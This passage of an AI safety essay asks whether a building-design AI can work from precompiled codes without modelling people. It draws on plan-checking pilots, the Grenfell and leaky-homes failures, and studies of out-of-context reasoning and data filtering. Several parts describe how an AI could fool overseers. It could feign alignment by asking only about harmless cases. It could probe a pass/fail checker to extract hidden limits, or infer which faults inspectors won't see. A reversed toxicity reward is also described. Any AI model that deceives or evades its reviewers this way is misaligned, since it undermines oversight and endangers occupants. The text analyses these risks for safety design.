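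AI has made proofs much easier to produce. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write the software as well as the proof, it succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These rates measure how often AI met a specification, so they don't measure whether the specification was right.

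Ammann concludes that as proof search grows, more of the trust rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so these are what people most need to understand and audit. The programme is therefore working on tools that help people express what they want, find hidden assumptions and see edge cases. It also treats the choice of acceptable risk as a social question, and holds that the people a specification affects should have a say in it. For example, office workers who will use the stairs have a claim to be consulted about the 60 seconds.

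Some of these tools would need a good model of people. davidad's original plan included AI services that look for outcomes that satisfy the current specification but that people would strongly disapprove of. For the office, such a service might show the engineers the 45 m route with nine turns so they can decide whether the specification should allow it. To find that example among thousands of harmless ones, the service has to predict what would alarm the engineers. A developer could keep it separate from the AI that designs the building and use it only before the design work starts. But if the service misses the same problems as the engineers, its failure to find any will make them more confident in a specification that is still wrong.

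## Who settles the cases that the code leaves open

Building codes have gaps, and people in several jobs deal with them. A plan reviewer reads the drawings before work starts, and inspectors visit the site. The building official interprets unclear clauses, and an owner who disagrees can appeal to a board. Owners can sue an architect or engineer whose design fails, which gives designers a reason to do more than the code requires. Committees revise the code as new problems appear. An AI that receives only the text of the code can't rely on any of these people, so its developer has to decide whom it can consult and when.

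### A phone booth, from query to ruling

The soundproof phone booth shows how this works, because the open texture of the word "room" leaves it unclear whether a booth is one. Suppose the AI's layout has four booths on each floor, and the invented clause from earlier requires a smoke detector in every room. The architect notices that someone has labelled the booths as furniture and sends the fire consultant a written question, which builders call a request for information (RFI). The consultant isn't sure either and asks the building official. The official reasons that detectors protect people who might not notice a fire themselves, such as someone on a call behind a soundproof door, and therefore rules that a booth is a room.

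Each booth now needs a wired detector, but the tenant wants to be able to move the booths. The booths' manufacturer instead proposes a fan that blows air from the booth towards the detector on the office ceiling, and a light inside the booth that flashes when the floor's alarm sounds.

The IBC covers such proposals in section 104.11 of its 2015 edition, which SBCA, a trade association for makers of structural components, reproduces in *Alternative materials and Research reports*. The official must approve an alternative that they find satisfactory, compliant with the intent of the code and at least equivalent to what the code prescribes. A local code on eCode360, an online library of municipal laws, requires the official to compare quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety. According to BNP Media's *2024 International Building Code Updates*, the 2024 edition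 moved the provision to section 104.2.3 and added rules on who may give technical opinions and what analysis must support them.

The official can also ask for tests. Suppose a laptop smouldering in the booth would set off a detector there after 20 seconds and the ceiling detector after 50 (both figures are invented). A test can measure the 30-second delay, but the provision doesn't specify whether that makes the alternative less safe. The official might accept the delay after predicting that anyone in the booth would smell the smoke first, so the AI doesn't have to make that prediction about a person.

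If the official refuses, the local code requires written reasons. Under the IBC, the developer can then appeal by arguing that the official misread the code's intent or that the alternative is at least as good, but the board can't waive a requirement. If the official approves, an inspector still has to check that the booths on site have the fan and the light. The ruling covers only this building, and an official in the next city may decide differently.

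*Request for information frequency and their turnaround time in construction projects* counted 53,042 requests for information (RFIs) on 168 projects in Australia and New Zealand, or about 316 per project. Larger and more complex projects had more RFIs per day and waited longer for answers. Most RFIs probably concern drawings, products and site conditions, so 316 is an upper limit on the average number of questions about the code. If one in twenty were about the code, an average project would need about 16 answers.

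### Why drafters can't close every gap

Better drafting would remove some of these questions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why it can't remove all of them. The paper compares an AI's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, which economists and legal scholars have long regarded as routinely impossible. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits exceptions that the parties presumably intend. They don't mean to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

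Several of the reasons apply to building codes. Drafters can't imagine every situation, and thinking about rare ones takes time and money. They may also leave out something that matters because no one could verify it at reasonable cost, such as whether staff will hesitate in front of an unmarked door.

Other gaps are deliberate. When people expect to know more later, they may do better to leave a term open and let a third party complete it. The IBC's provision for alternatives is one such gap. The drafters of the 2015 edition couldn't assess a material invented in 2020, so they left the decision to an official who would have the test results.

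Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on work by Holmström and Milgrom about jobs where an employer can measure only some tasks. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. For the office AI, this suggests giving less weight to floor area, which is easy to measure, if nobody can score whether the building is pleasant to work in.

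Human workers cope with incomplete contracts because outside institutions supply the missing terms, and both sides can roughly predict what those terms will be. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone then puts a vase in its path. If its reward counts only boxes, the robot will knock the vase over. A human mover whose contract also mentions only boxes walks around it, because courts would probably treat reasonable care as an implied term and the mover expects to be criticised or fired for breaking things.

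Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems must learn to make the same predictions. They oppose building in a fixed list of norms because norms depend on the situation. Nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, unless perhaps the vase was sacred. An aligned AI would have to predict which actions the community would judge wrongful, and such a prediction is a human model, which precompilation is meant to avoid.

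Precompilation can keep these predictions outside the AI if the official supplies the missing terms on request. But someone has to recognise that the code leaves a case open. The mover sees the vase and thinks about it, whereas a robot whose reward doesn't mention vases has no reason to stop. The office AI would ask about a booth only if its rules marked booths as doubtful. Software could flag any object that doesn't appear in earlier approved designs without knowing anything about people. But it would miss familiar objects in unfamiliar uses, such as an ordinary corridor where staff will obviously hold meetings.

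### Leaky homes in New Zealand

New Zealand shows what can happen when a code leaves a lot open and the institutions around it are weak. The Building Act 1991 introduced a performance-based code, whose clause on rain required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage.

During the 1990s, builders put up many homes with smooth plastered or fibre-cement walls, often without eaves or a drainage cavity behind the cladding. Rain entered at windows and joints and could not dry out. A change in the timber rules had also allowed untreated pine in wall frames, and the frames rotted. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected and that the total cost would be NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

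A wall that rotted its own frame plainly violated the performance-based clause, so that clause was not wrong. The text's defects were in the lower-level rules, which allowed untreated timber, and in guidance that had too little detail on the new walls. There was also too little evidence of how these walls would perform over many years in local weather. Enforcement failed separately, as councils and private certifiers approved drawings that barely showed how the joints would keep water out, and their inspections missed many of the faults. The government's 2002 inquiry, led by Don Hunn, found failings throughout the industry rather than a single cause.

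Liability was supposed to make builders careful, but many of the companies responsible had closed by the time the owners sued. Private certifiers lost their insurance and left the business. Councils were often the only defendants with money, so ratepayers and owners each paid for much of the damage.

Parliament replaced the Act in 2004, and regulators restored much of the missing detail. Wall frames generally had to be made of treated timber. New official guidance scored each wall for risks such as height, exposure to wind and lack of eaves, and called for a drained cavity where the score was high. This was precompilation in response to a failure, as was the frequency limit for footbridges after the Millennium Bridge.

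### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the building in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. English building regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". The public inquiry concluded in 2019 that the tower's walls did not meet this requirement.

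The inquiry's final report, in September 2024, traced the causes over decades. Part of the problem was the text of the government's guidance on meeting the fire requirement. It relied partly on a rating called Class 0, which came from small tests of a panel's surface and showed little about how its core would burn. In 2001, panels with a polyethylene core had burned violently in a large test for the government, which kept the results confidential and didn't tighten the guidance.

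The evidence also had problems that better wording would not have solved. The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed how badly they burned when folded into the shape used on the tower. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a test wall and left them out of its description of the test. Certification bodies failed to question such claims.

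Enforcement failed as well. The borough's building control department did not properly examine the choice of materials, and the firms involved in choosing them each thought someone else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe. In 2018, the government banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres high. This rule is much easier to check than "adequately resist", but a manufacturer could still lie about whether a product is combustible.

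An office AI that trusted product certificates could have chosen the same panels and validly proved that they met the guidance. It might have noticed the danger from chemistry alone, if its developer had asked it to compare the certificates with what it knew about burning plastic. But suspecting that a company had tampered with a test requires some understanding of why people cheat, which precompilation leaves out. Grenfell also weakens the case for relying on officials to fill the gaps, since officials didn't fill them there.

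### AI plan checking in American cities

Since 2025, several American cities have tried AI tools that check building plans, usually before a human reviewer sees them. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, LA County began piloting eCheck, software from the Australian company Archistar (LA County, 2025). At first it checked plans for single-family homes against zoning rules only, and results could take up to ten business days. The City of Los Angeles' *City Launches Beta Testing of AI Tool to Further Expedite Palisades Rebuilding* describes a voluntary check that owners could use before applying for a permit. In both places, plans submitted by early users helped train the tool.

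According to LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), by March 2026 the software could also check features such as smoke alarms, room sizes and stairs, but not yet structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. County planners still review the reports, and Gordon, writing for Archistar, says that each plan goes through three human reviews before a city or county planner sees it. In its part of the county presentation, Archistar claims that some cities allow fully automated approval, but it doesn't name them.

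California's government says local authorities issued permits in the burned areas three times faster than in the five years before the fires, but that doesn't establish that the AI helped. CalMatters' *After devastating fires, L.A. made one part of rebuilding easy* (2026) suggests some of the speed may come from rule changes, such as quicker approval for homes similar to the ones that burned. StateScoop describes a city pilot in which some plans can skip the plan check if they are certified as meeting the residential code, though inspectors still visit the finished homes.

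Seattle has published much better measurements in its *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, which covers a trial from March to October 2025. The tool, CivCheck, uses AI to read the plans and then applies fixed rules to the extracted data. The city took 29 applications that staff had already rejected as incomplete and compared CivCheck's results with the staff's reasons. CivCheck found 48 of the 55 reasons it had been set up to look for, or 87%. Staff had given another 35 reasons outside the trial's scope, so the tool found 53% of all 90.

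In a second test, CivCheck made 1,262 checks of whether 57 designs complied with the codes, and it agreed with the reviewers' final decisions in 91.7% of them. In 6.4% of the checks, it passed something that a reviewer wanted corrected. That is about 81 checks, or between one and two per design. The 6.4% is a share of all checks, including the many where nothing was wrong, so CivCheck must have missed a larger share of the real faults.

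The city estimated that the median time to get through the first screening would have fallen from 54.5 days to 29 if applicants had corrected everything CivCheck found. It recommended a further trial limited to checking whether applications are complete, with normal city review afterwards. The original trial covered houses and other small residential buildings under a simpler code, so it provides little evidence about an eight-storey office.

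Honolulu reports larger gains. According to figures from the city and CivCheck's owner in Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, the average number of review cycles for one- and two-family homes fell from 3.4 to 1.4, and the time applicants spent in the process fell from 73 days to 32.5. But Honolulu also introduced a new permit platform in the same overhaul, so CivCheck may not account for all of the improvement. The head of the city's permitting department told Sequeira that AI can't necessarily decide the greyer areas, such as a project that meets the basic rules but has an unusual site. Most of the cities Sequeira describes have bought software to help find errors and still leave the rulings to their staff.

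### What an AI should do with an open case

A design AI has four main options when it reaches a case that the code doesn't settle.

| Response | Main cost | What the AI learns about people |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to use the doubtful feature | Loses good designs, especially new kinds | Nothing beyond the code |
| Follow the strictest reading | Wastes money or space, and sometimes no reading is strictest | Nothing beyond the code |
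| Ask a person | Delay and staff time | The answer, and the reasons if it sees them |
| Ask a separate interpreting system | Wrong answers, and people to check them | Potentially a great deal, because each question is cheap |

Refusing doubtful features works well for ordinary buildings. The AI can replace a phone booth with a small room that has its own detector, and the tenant loses only some flexibility. For a new kind of building or machine, nearly every feature may be doubtful, so refusing them would leave the AI with nothing to design.

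The strictest reading is often a sensible default. For example, the AI can treat the booth as a room for fire detection and count its occupant when it calculates stair width. But "adequate space around a boiler" has no strictest reading, because more space is always possible. The heavy fire door doesn't have one either, because being strict about fire makes the access clause harder to meet.

In 4 of the 29 applications in Seattle's trial, CivCheck called for a land survey that staff had decided was unnecessary. One site had steep slopes, which would normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. Staff consulted the city's geotechnical team and waived the requirement. If an AI had applied the requirement strictly, the owner would have had to pay for a survey of slopes that the project didn't touch.

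Asking a person allows such exceptions, but takes longer. It can reveal surprisingly little about people if the AI receives only a yes or a no. If officials approve 90% of requests, an average answer contains

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

of information. Sixteen answers would contain at most about 7.5 bits, while a single page of written reasons could reveal far more about how officials think. The developer could give the reasons to the engineers who maintain the rules and only the verdict to the AI.

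The official also needs enough information to decide well, and independent test results would help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an economic model by Aghion and Tirole that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out in practice. An official who knows only what the AI has reported about the booth has formal authority, but in practice may just approve what the AI proposes.

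They also suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for human input might be a sign that it shares people's goals, since interference hinders a badly aligned system more. But they point out that an AI could fake this sign by asking often about harmless matters and keeping quiet about those where it expects a refusal. The rules, rather than the AI, should therefore determine which of the office's cases go to the official.

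A separate interpreting system, such as an LLM given past rulings, could answer within seconds. It has the same weakness as an LLM translator that the office AI can consult throughout the design. The developer could limit the number of questions and have a person confirm any answer that affects safety. These safeguards would remove much of the time saved, though the interpreter could still help the official by finding similar cases.

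For the office, it is probably best to take the strictest reading where there is one and it costs little, and to send the remaining questions to a person before the AI starts optimising. The architect could ask whether a booth with a fan and a warning light is acceptable in general, rather than about booth 14 on the fifth floor. The answer then becomes a rule for every design the AI considers, and the AI can't tailor the question to a layout it has already selected.

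### When rulings become training data

If the developer instead retrains the AI towards designs that the official approved, the AI still has no explicit model of the official, but the retraining favours whatever persuades the official. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this drift through repeated review and call it outer-loop optimisation.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 10% of the AI's bad designs look plausible, and that the official wrongly approves 25% of those but only 5% of the other bad ones. At first, 7% of bad designs get through. After each round, engineers retrain the AI to produce each kind of design in proportion to how often it was produced and approved. If p is the share of bad designs that look plausible, the next version has a share of

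0.25p / (0.25p + 0.05(1 − p)).

The share rises from 10% to 36%, then 74%, then 93%. After three rounds, the official approves about 24% of bad designs, although the official is as careful as before and the AI has never tried to predict anyone's reaction. Good designs also become more common, because the official approves them even more often, so the product may well improve overall. But the remaining bad designs are increasingly the ones that the official can't recognise.

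Speed is one reason to agree with Kumar and Garrabrant that this pressure is weaker than optimisation inside the system. An AI with a good model of the official could try 100,000 designs on that model overnight and submit the most persuasive one, whereas the outer loop has to wait for a real person to make each ruling. This argument is convincing for a single office with a few dozen rulings. It is less convincing for a company that sells design software everywhere and could collect a very large number of rulings from hundreds of officials. Kumar and Garrabrant do not measure either pressure.

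The reviewers' judgement can also become part of the AI's search. During Seattle's trial, CivCheck adjusted its checks to fit the reviewers' interpretations more closely, and its accuracy improved. That suits a tool that warns applicants about likely corrections, but it also makes the checker, to some extent, a model of the reviewers. If a developer made the checker a constraint in the office AI's search, the AI would be optimising directly against that model.

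It is safer for the developer to keep rulings out of the AI's training and for people to turn the important ones into clauses of the code, which apply to every design. Other officials, architects and tenants can then read the new clauses and object to them. This is slow, because a change has to wait for the International Code Council's next edition, which comes out every three years, and then for cities to adopt it. A local official can publish an interpretation sooner.

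Revision also depends on someone acting on the evidence. The developers of the office AI would hear quickly about a clause that blocks a profitable layout, but they might never hear about one that permits a dangerous wall. The government in England saw panels with a polyethylene core burn violently 17 years before it banned combustible cladding on tall blocks of flats.

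## What a system can learn about people from the codes

A developer who keeps officials' rulings out of the office AI's training still has to give it the code, which people wrote and which contains information about people. Human information leakage occurs when a system receives information about people through its task, its rules or its feedback. The ignorance claim is that a system working from the rules doesn't acquire a usable model of people. This claim can still be true despite some leakage, depending on what kind of information the system receives.

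### Bodies, beliefs and motives

A reader who understood English and physics but had never met a person would learn quite a lot about people from American building and accessibility rules.

| Rule | What the reader could infer |
|---|---|
| A 4-inch (102 mm) sphere must not fit through most gaps in a guardrail | Some people are very small and crawl into gaps |
| Handrails must be 34 to 38 inches above the stair | Roughly where a standing adult's hand is |
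| Many interior doors must open with a force of 5 pounds | How weak some people are |
| Fire alarms in public areas need lights as well as sound | Some people can't hear |
| Doors from crowded halls must open outwards at a push on a bar | A frightened crowd presses forward and may not manage a latch |
| Some exits may stay locked for 15 seconds after someone pushes them | Owners expect some people to leave with stolen goods |
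| Walls near a plot boundary need more fire resistance | Different people own neighbouring plots |
| An official who acts in good faith is not personally liable for damages | People sue each other |

Most technical clauses concern people's bodies, including their size, strength, speed and senses. An AI could use hand height to design a better or worse handrail, but to persuade an engineer to approve a weak column, it would need to know what the engineer notices, believes and wants. In a comment on *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Shah gave distance from manipulation as the main safety reason for avoiding human models, and a table of reach heights brings an AI hardly any closer to manipulating people.

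The clauses about theft and lawsuits are closer to what a manipulator needs, but they are crude. Knowing that people sometimes steal would be of little help in deceiving a particular inspector.

The most useful information for a deceptive system is probably in the administrative chapter, which lists the inspections. The IBC requires an inspection of a building's frame before builders cover it. A system could infer that hardly anyone will look behind the plasterboard afterwards, which would help it hide a fault more than stair dimensions would. The office AI doesn't need that chapter to draw a building, so the developer can leave it out.

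### Preferences in the state of the world

Leaving out chapters of a code doesn't remove the information about people that even abstract tasks contain. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that this information is there, and they cite research on how much a machine can infer from a world that people have arranged to suit themselves.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a door. She forgets to tell it not to break the vase in the way. The robot has never watched Alice, but it can see that the vase is still intact after she has been walking around the room for some time. Someone walking at random would likely have broken the vase, so Alice probably cares about it.

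To turn this into an algorithm, they describe Alice's preferences by a set of weights, θ, on features such as the number of broken vases. For any θ, the robot can calculate how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state, s₀, by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ).

The robot then chooses the θ that makes this probability largest and combines that value with its instructions. The calculation assumes that Alice usually picks the better option when it is much better, and chooses almost at random when the options are nearly equal.

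In small simulated rooms, the robot avoided the vase and a moving toy train. It also learned to pick apples, although its instructions gave no reward for anything. Alice had left two apples in a basket near some trees, so the robot inferred that she wanted apples and picked more. It failed in a room where the vase was far from any route that Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it.

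Shah and colleagues gave the robot the laws of its world and a hand-written list of features, and they call these assumptions unrealistic. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this information with learned models. Its algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of a robot performing it.

Buildings contain the same kind of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet shows no wear, people must have been avoiding it, so the robot can infer that it should avoid the carpet too.

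The office AI would find such evidence in any sample of existing designs, including one that the developer supplies for quantilisation. Suppose that 95% of offices would have windows beside the desks if people liked daylight, and 50% would if people didn't care. Ten plans that all have windows beside the desks would then multiply the odds that people like daylight by (0.95/0.5)¹⁰, or about 600, so the AI could learn this preference even if the code had no clause about daylight.

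People write codes to suit themselves, but a code contains no evidence about a hazard that no drafter ever met. The AI can't infer what the drafters failed to consider, however cleverly it reads the text.

### Facts that nobody stated

A developer might try to limit leakage by removing descriptive names, so that "wheelchair turning space" becomes "region 17", with a minimum diameter and no explanation. An experiment on language models suggests that this may not be enough.

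*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 additional training on distances between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". The places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but none of the roughly 5,000 examples for each place named it. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that the model couldn't rely on a close neighbour. The researchers added some error to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

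The researchers then asked the model which city "City 50337" was, without showing it any of the distances or letting it reason in writing. Averaged over ten training runs, it gave the right name 56% of the time. It also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. When the researchers instead put up to 200 training examples in the prompt, the model essentially failed.

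In other experiments, models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write down the function. Researchers also trained some models on flips of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time and others on flips of one that did so 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen from the probabilities it assigned. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

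The models performed poorly when the hidden structure was more complicated, such as a mixture of two functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer such structure in situations that matter for safety, which would need much more complex inferences from messier data.

Later work has found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites a study by Betley and colleagues in which models learned to choose risky options and could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested whether a model could explain new observations using facts from its earlier training. After learning descriptions of several invented chatbots, GPT-4o could name at least one of them from samples of that chatbot's replies. A general model could similarly look at region 17, recall what it has read about wheelchairs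 and work out what the region is for.

That step depends on the model's earlier training. The distances alone determine a point on the globe, but GPT-3.5 could call that point Paris only because its training text had already covered Paris. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* supports this reading, since it found that the extra training often just pushes a model towards a concept it already has. An office AI that was never trained on human writing has no concept of a person. It might infer that many of its rules fit an object about 1.7 m tall that moves at walking pace, but it could not connect that object with anything that has opinions or approves drawings. Removing names therefore protects much better against such a system than against one trained on internet text.

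### Constraints with the sign reversed

Facts about bodies can be dangerous even if they don't help anyone manipulate people, because a rule that describes what harms people also describes how to harm them. For example, a designer needs to know which gases are poisonous to keep them out of an office, but someone could use the same knowledge to poison the staff.

An optimiser that penalises harm can easily be made to search for it. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes how a group took drug-design software that penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic, and made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, the software produced tens of thousands of candidate poisons, including known chemical weapons. Nobody made or tested the new ones, so their toxicity is only a prediction. The group published the result as a warning and withheld the details.

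Sign errors also happen by accident. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports a bug that reversed the reward while a language model was learning from human ratings. The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so ratings meant to discourage such text trained the model to write nothing else. The team discovered this only after the training had finished.

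How bad a reversal would be depends partly on how the developer writes the constraint. If the ceiling clause is a plain condition, any ceiling below 2,286 mm satisfies its reverse, even one of 2,285 mm. If the clause is a score, such as 2,286 minus the height, an optimiser that maximises it will lower the ceiling to the floor. Conditions are therefore safer, but optimisers often work better with scores, because a score shows which of two failing designs is closer to passing.

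The danger is small for the office, because building codes are already public and a deliberately lethal building would take years to construct in full view of inspectors. The danger is much larger for a narrow AI that designs chemicals or organisms, because its safety rules might include an accurate model of what kills people and its product could fit in a bottle. Such an AI could have no model of human psychology and still be extremely dangerous if misused. The developer could keep the model of toxicity in a separate checker, so that the designing system never contains it.

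### Numbers without reasons, and answers without numbers

The easiest way to reduce leakage is to give the AI the numbers without the reasons for them. The International Code Council's commentary, the committee minutes and the research behind a clause reveal much more about how people think than the clause itself does. The AI can still satisfy the rules without this material, but it can't notice when a rule no longer serves its purpose.

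A stricter developer could withhold the numbers too, and let the AI submit designs to a checker that returns only a pass or a fail. This hides much less than it seems to. Suppose the AI doesn't know the stair clause but has a design for a floor of 300 people that passes with 4,096 mm of stair. It changes only the width. It tries 2,048 mm, which fails, and then 3,072 mm, halfway between the two, which passes. Each answer halves the remaining range:

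4,096 → 2,048 → 1,024 → … → 2 → 1.

Twelve yes-or-no answers can distinguish 4,096 (2¹²) widths, which is enough to find the limit, 2,280 mm, to the millimetre. Twelve more answers for a floor of 200 people give a limit of 1,520 mm. Dividing each limit by the number of people gives 7.6 mm per person both times, so the AI has learned the stair factor.

The AI can learn about behaviour in the same way. If it relabels the floor's meeting rooms as offices and searches again, the limit falls by about 365 mm, as in the earlier example. From 36 one-word answers, it has learned the stair factor and that people crowd together in meeting rooms.

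Soliman-Junior and colleagues judged 1,801 healthcare requirements translatable. If each contained one such limit, finding them all would take about 22,000 queries, fewer than the 100,000 designs that the office AI compared in an earlier example. The AI can also find a limit without trying to. Any search that makes the stairs as narrow as the checker allows will stop at 2,280 mm, and the finished drawing will contain that hidden limit.

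This matters little for a published code, but more if the checker contains something the developer wants to hide, such as a detailed simulation of a crowd or a language model that predicts what officials will accept. Limiting queries gives a firm guarantee, because k pass-or-fail answers carry at most k bits of information. With 20 answers, the AI can distinguish at most about a million possibilities. But it then has to get most of the design right without help, and a strong optimiser normally relies on checking a very large number of designs.

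### Hiding information about people

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a broader version of this idea. He worried that an AI trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say, instead of giving the answer its own information supported. If the AI had no information about people, it couldn't make that prediction, and answering honestly might be easier to learn.

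He decided that this probably wasn't a good approach. Some information about people would inevitably leak, since any human artefact is evidence of how people reason and which concepts they find natural. He thought moderate leakage might be harmless but would be quite uncomfortable relying on that. He also objected to any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at inference. He would return to the idea only if other approaches failed.

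It is also difficult to confirm by inspection that a system doesn't know about people. A developer could test for this by training a second system to extract facts about people from the first one's internal states. But if the second system answers correctly, it may have learned the facts during its own training, and if it is too weak to do that, it may miss information that the first system has disguised. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on knowing what went into the first system's training data.

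Christiano's main objection is less serious for the office AI because it designs floors and doesn't answer questions, so its developer isn't relying on ignorance to make it honest. Learning a few facts about handrails would not ruin the plan, although the same facts might be more useful to a much more capable system.

### Filtering the training data

The best evidence that a model can be kept from learning a subject comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological weapons. The simplest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version, used in the last phase of training, passed these documents to a second model and restored those it classified as harmless.

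The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed subject and showed no measurable loss elsewhere. They also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of further training on it. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training, usually fail within a few hundred such steps.

However, filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones when given a passage that contained the answer. A second technique, which disrupts how a model processes the subject, prevented models from using the passage, but none of the defences tested withstood further training combined with a helpful passage. An office AI that is ignorant of people could likewise use whatever facts the code contains.

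This is not always a disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous knowledge out of a model and give trusted users access to it through a database. The office developer could similarly supply a few facts about occupants for one project without building those facts into the model.

Models don't use such material perfectly. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not completely solve a task based on a structure given only in the prompt. But both did markedly better than smaller open models. Since both have also been replaced, a developer shouldn't count on this weakness.

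Later filtering results are encouraging, within the same limits. In 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medical knowledge from models by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. They found that this did less damage to other abilities and that filtering became more effective as models grew.

Filtering probably wouldn't work for knowledge of people. Facts about dangerous viruses are precise and occur in a small share of documents, whereas nearly everything people write contains evidence of what they want and how they argue. A filter that removed all of that evidence would leave almost no text. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, because other researchers who filtered out toxic text got disappointing results. Understanding people seems more like a tendency than a list of facts. A developer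 who wants an AI without that understanding would do better to start with data that isn't human writing.

### Systems that have never read human writing

Such systems exist in 2026, and some work very well. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from data on their sequences and measured structures. GraphCast, also from DeepMind, learned from about four decades of weather records and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learned from trillions of letters of DNA and can generate new sequences.

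Evo 2's training data included human genomes, and it can estimate which changes to a human gene are likely to cause disease. It therefore has information about human bodies but none about human opinions. As a precaution against misuse, its developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. Other researchers later recovered part of the model's missing ability with these viruses by training it further on them.

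Two systems from Google are closer to the office AI. AlphaGeometry's language model learned from 100 million computer-generated geometry problems and proofs. It worked with a program that makes logical deductions, and together they solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, about as many as an average gold medallist. People first translated the problems into AlphaGeometry's formal language, which is a small example of precompilation. Google has also used a system that arranges the components of a computer chip to reduce wire length and congestion, a task much like laying out a floor. Outside researchers dispute whether it does better than older software.

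None of these systems could read a building code, notice that it is unclear and ask about it. Each does one kind of task, and people have prepared its inputs and chosen how to measure success. A tool that sizes beams and arranges rooms could be built the same way, by training it on simulated structures and randomly generated floor plans. Kumar and Garrabrant expected that an AI trained in a computer-generated environment would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

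The leading general models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, learned from enormous amounts of human writing and can already explain why a guardrail has narrow gaps. Most developers who want an AI to handle varied engineering work now start from such a model. A thorough code reduces the model's need to reason about people, since the model can look up the stair width instead of estimating how a crowd would move. But the model can still reason about people, and an instruction to use only the code is hard to enforce when nobody can reliably see which knowledge the model is using.

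A general model can also call a specialised one. An assistant that reads the developer's emails, translates the building code and runs a layout tool would be far more convenient than the tool alone. The layout tool would still have no information about people, but the assistant would have a great deal, and it would choose which of the tool's designs to show the architect and how to describe them.

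*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists narrow knowledge as one limit a developer can set on an AI, alongside limits on what it can do and how far ahead it can plan. The last two don't require the AI to know little, so a developer could still apply them to an office AI with broad knowledge.
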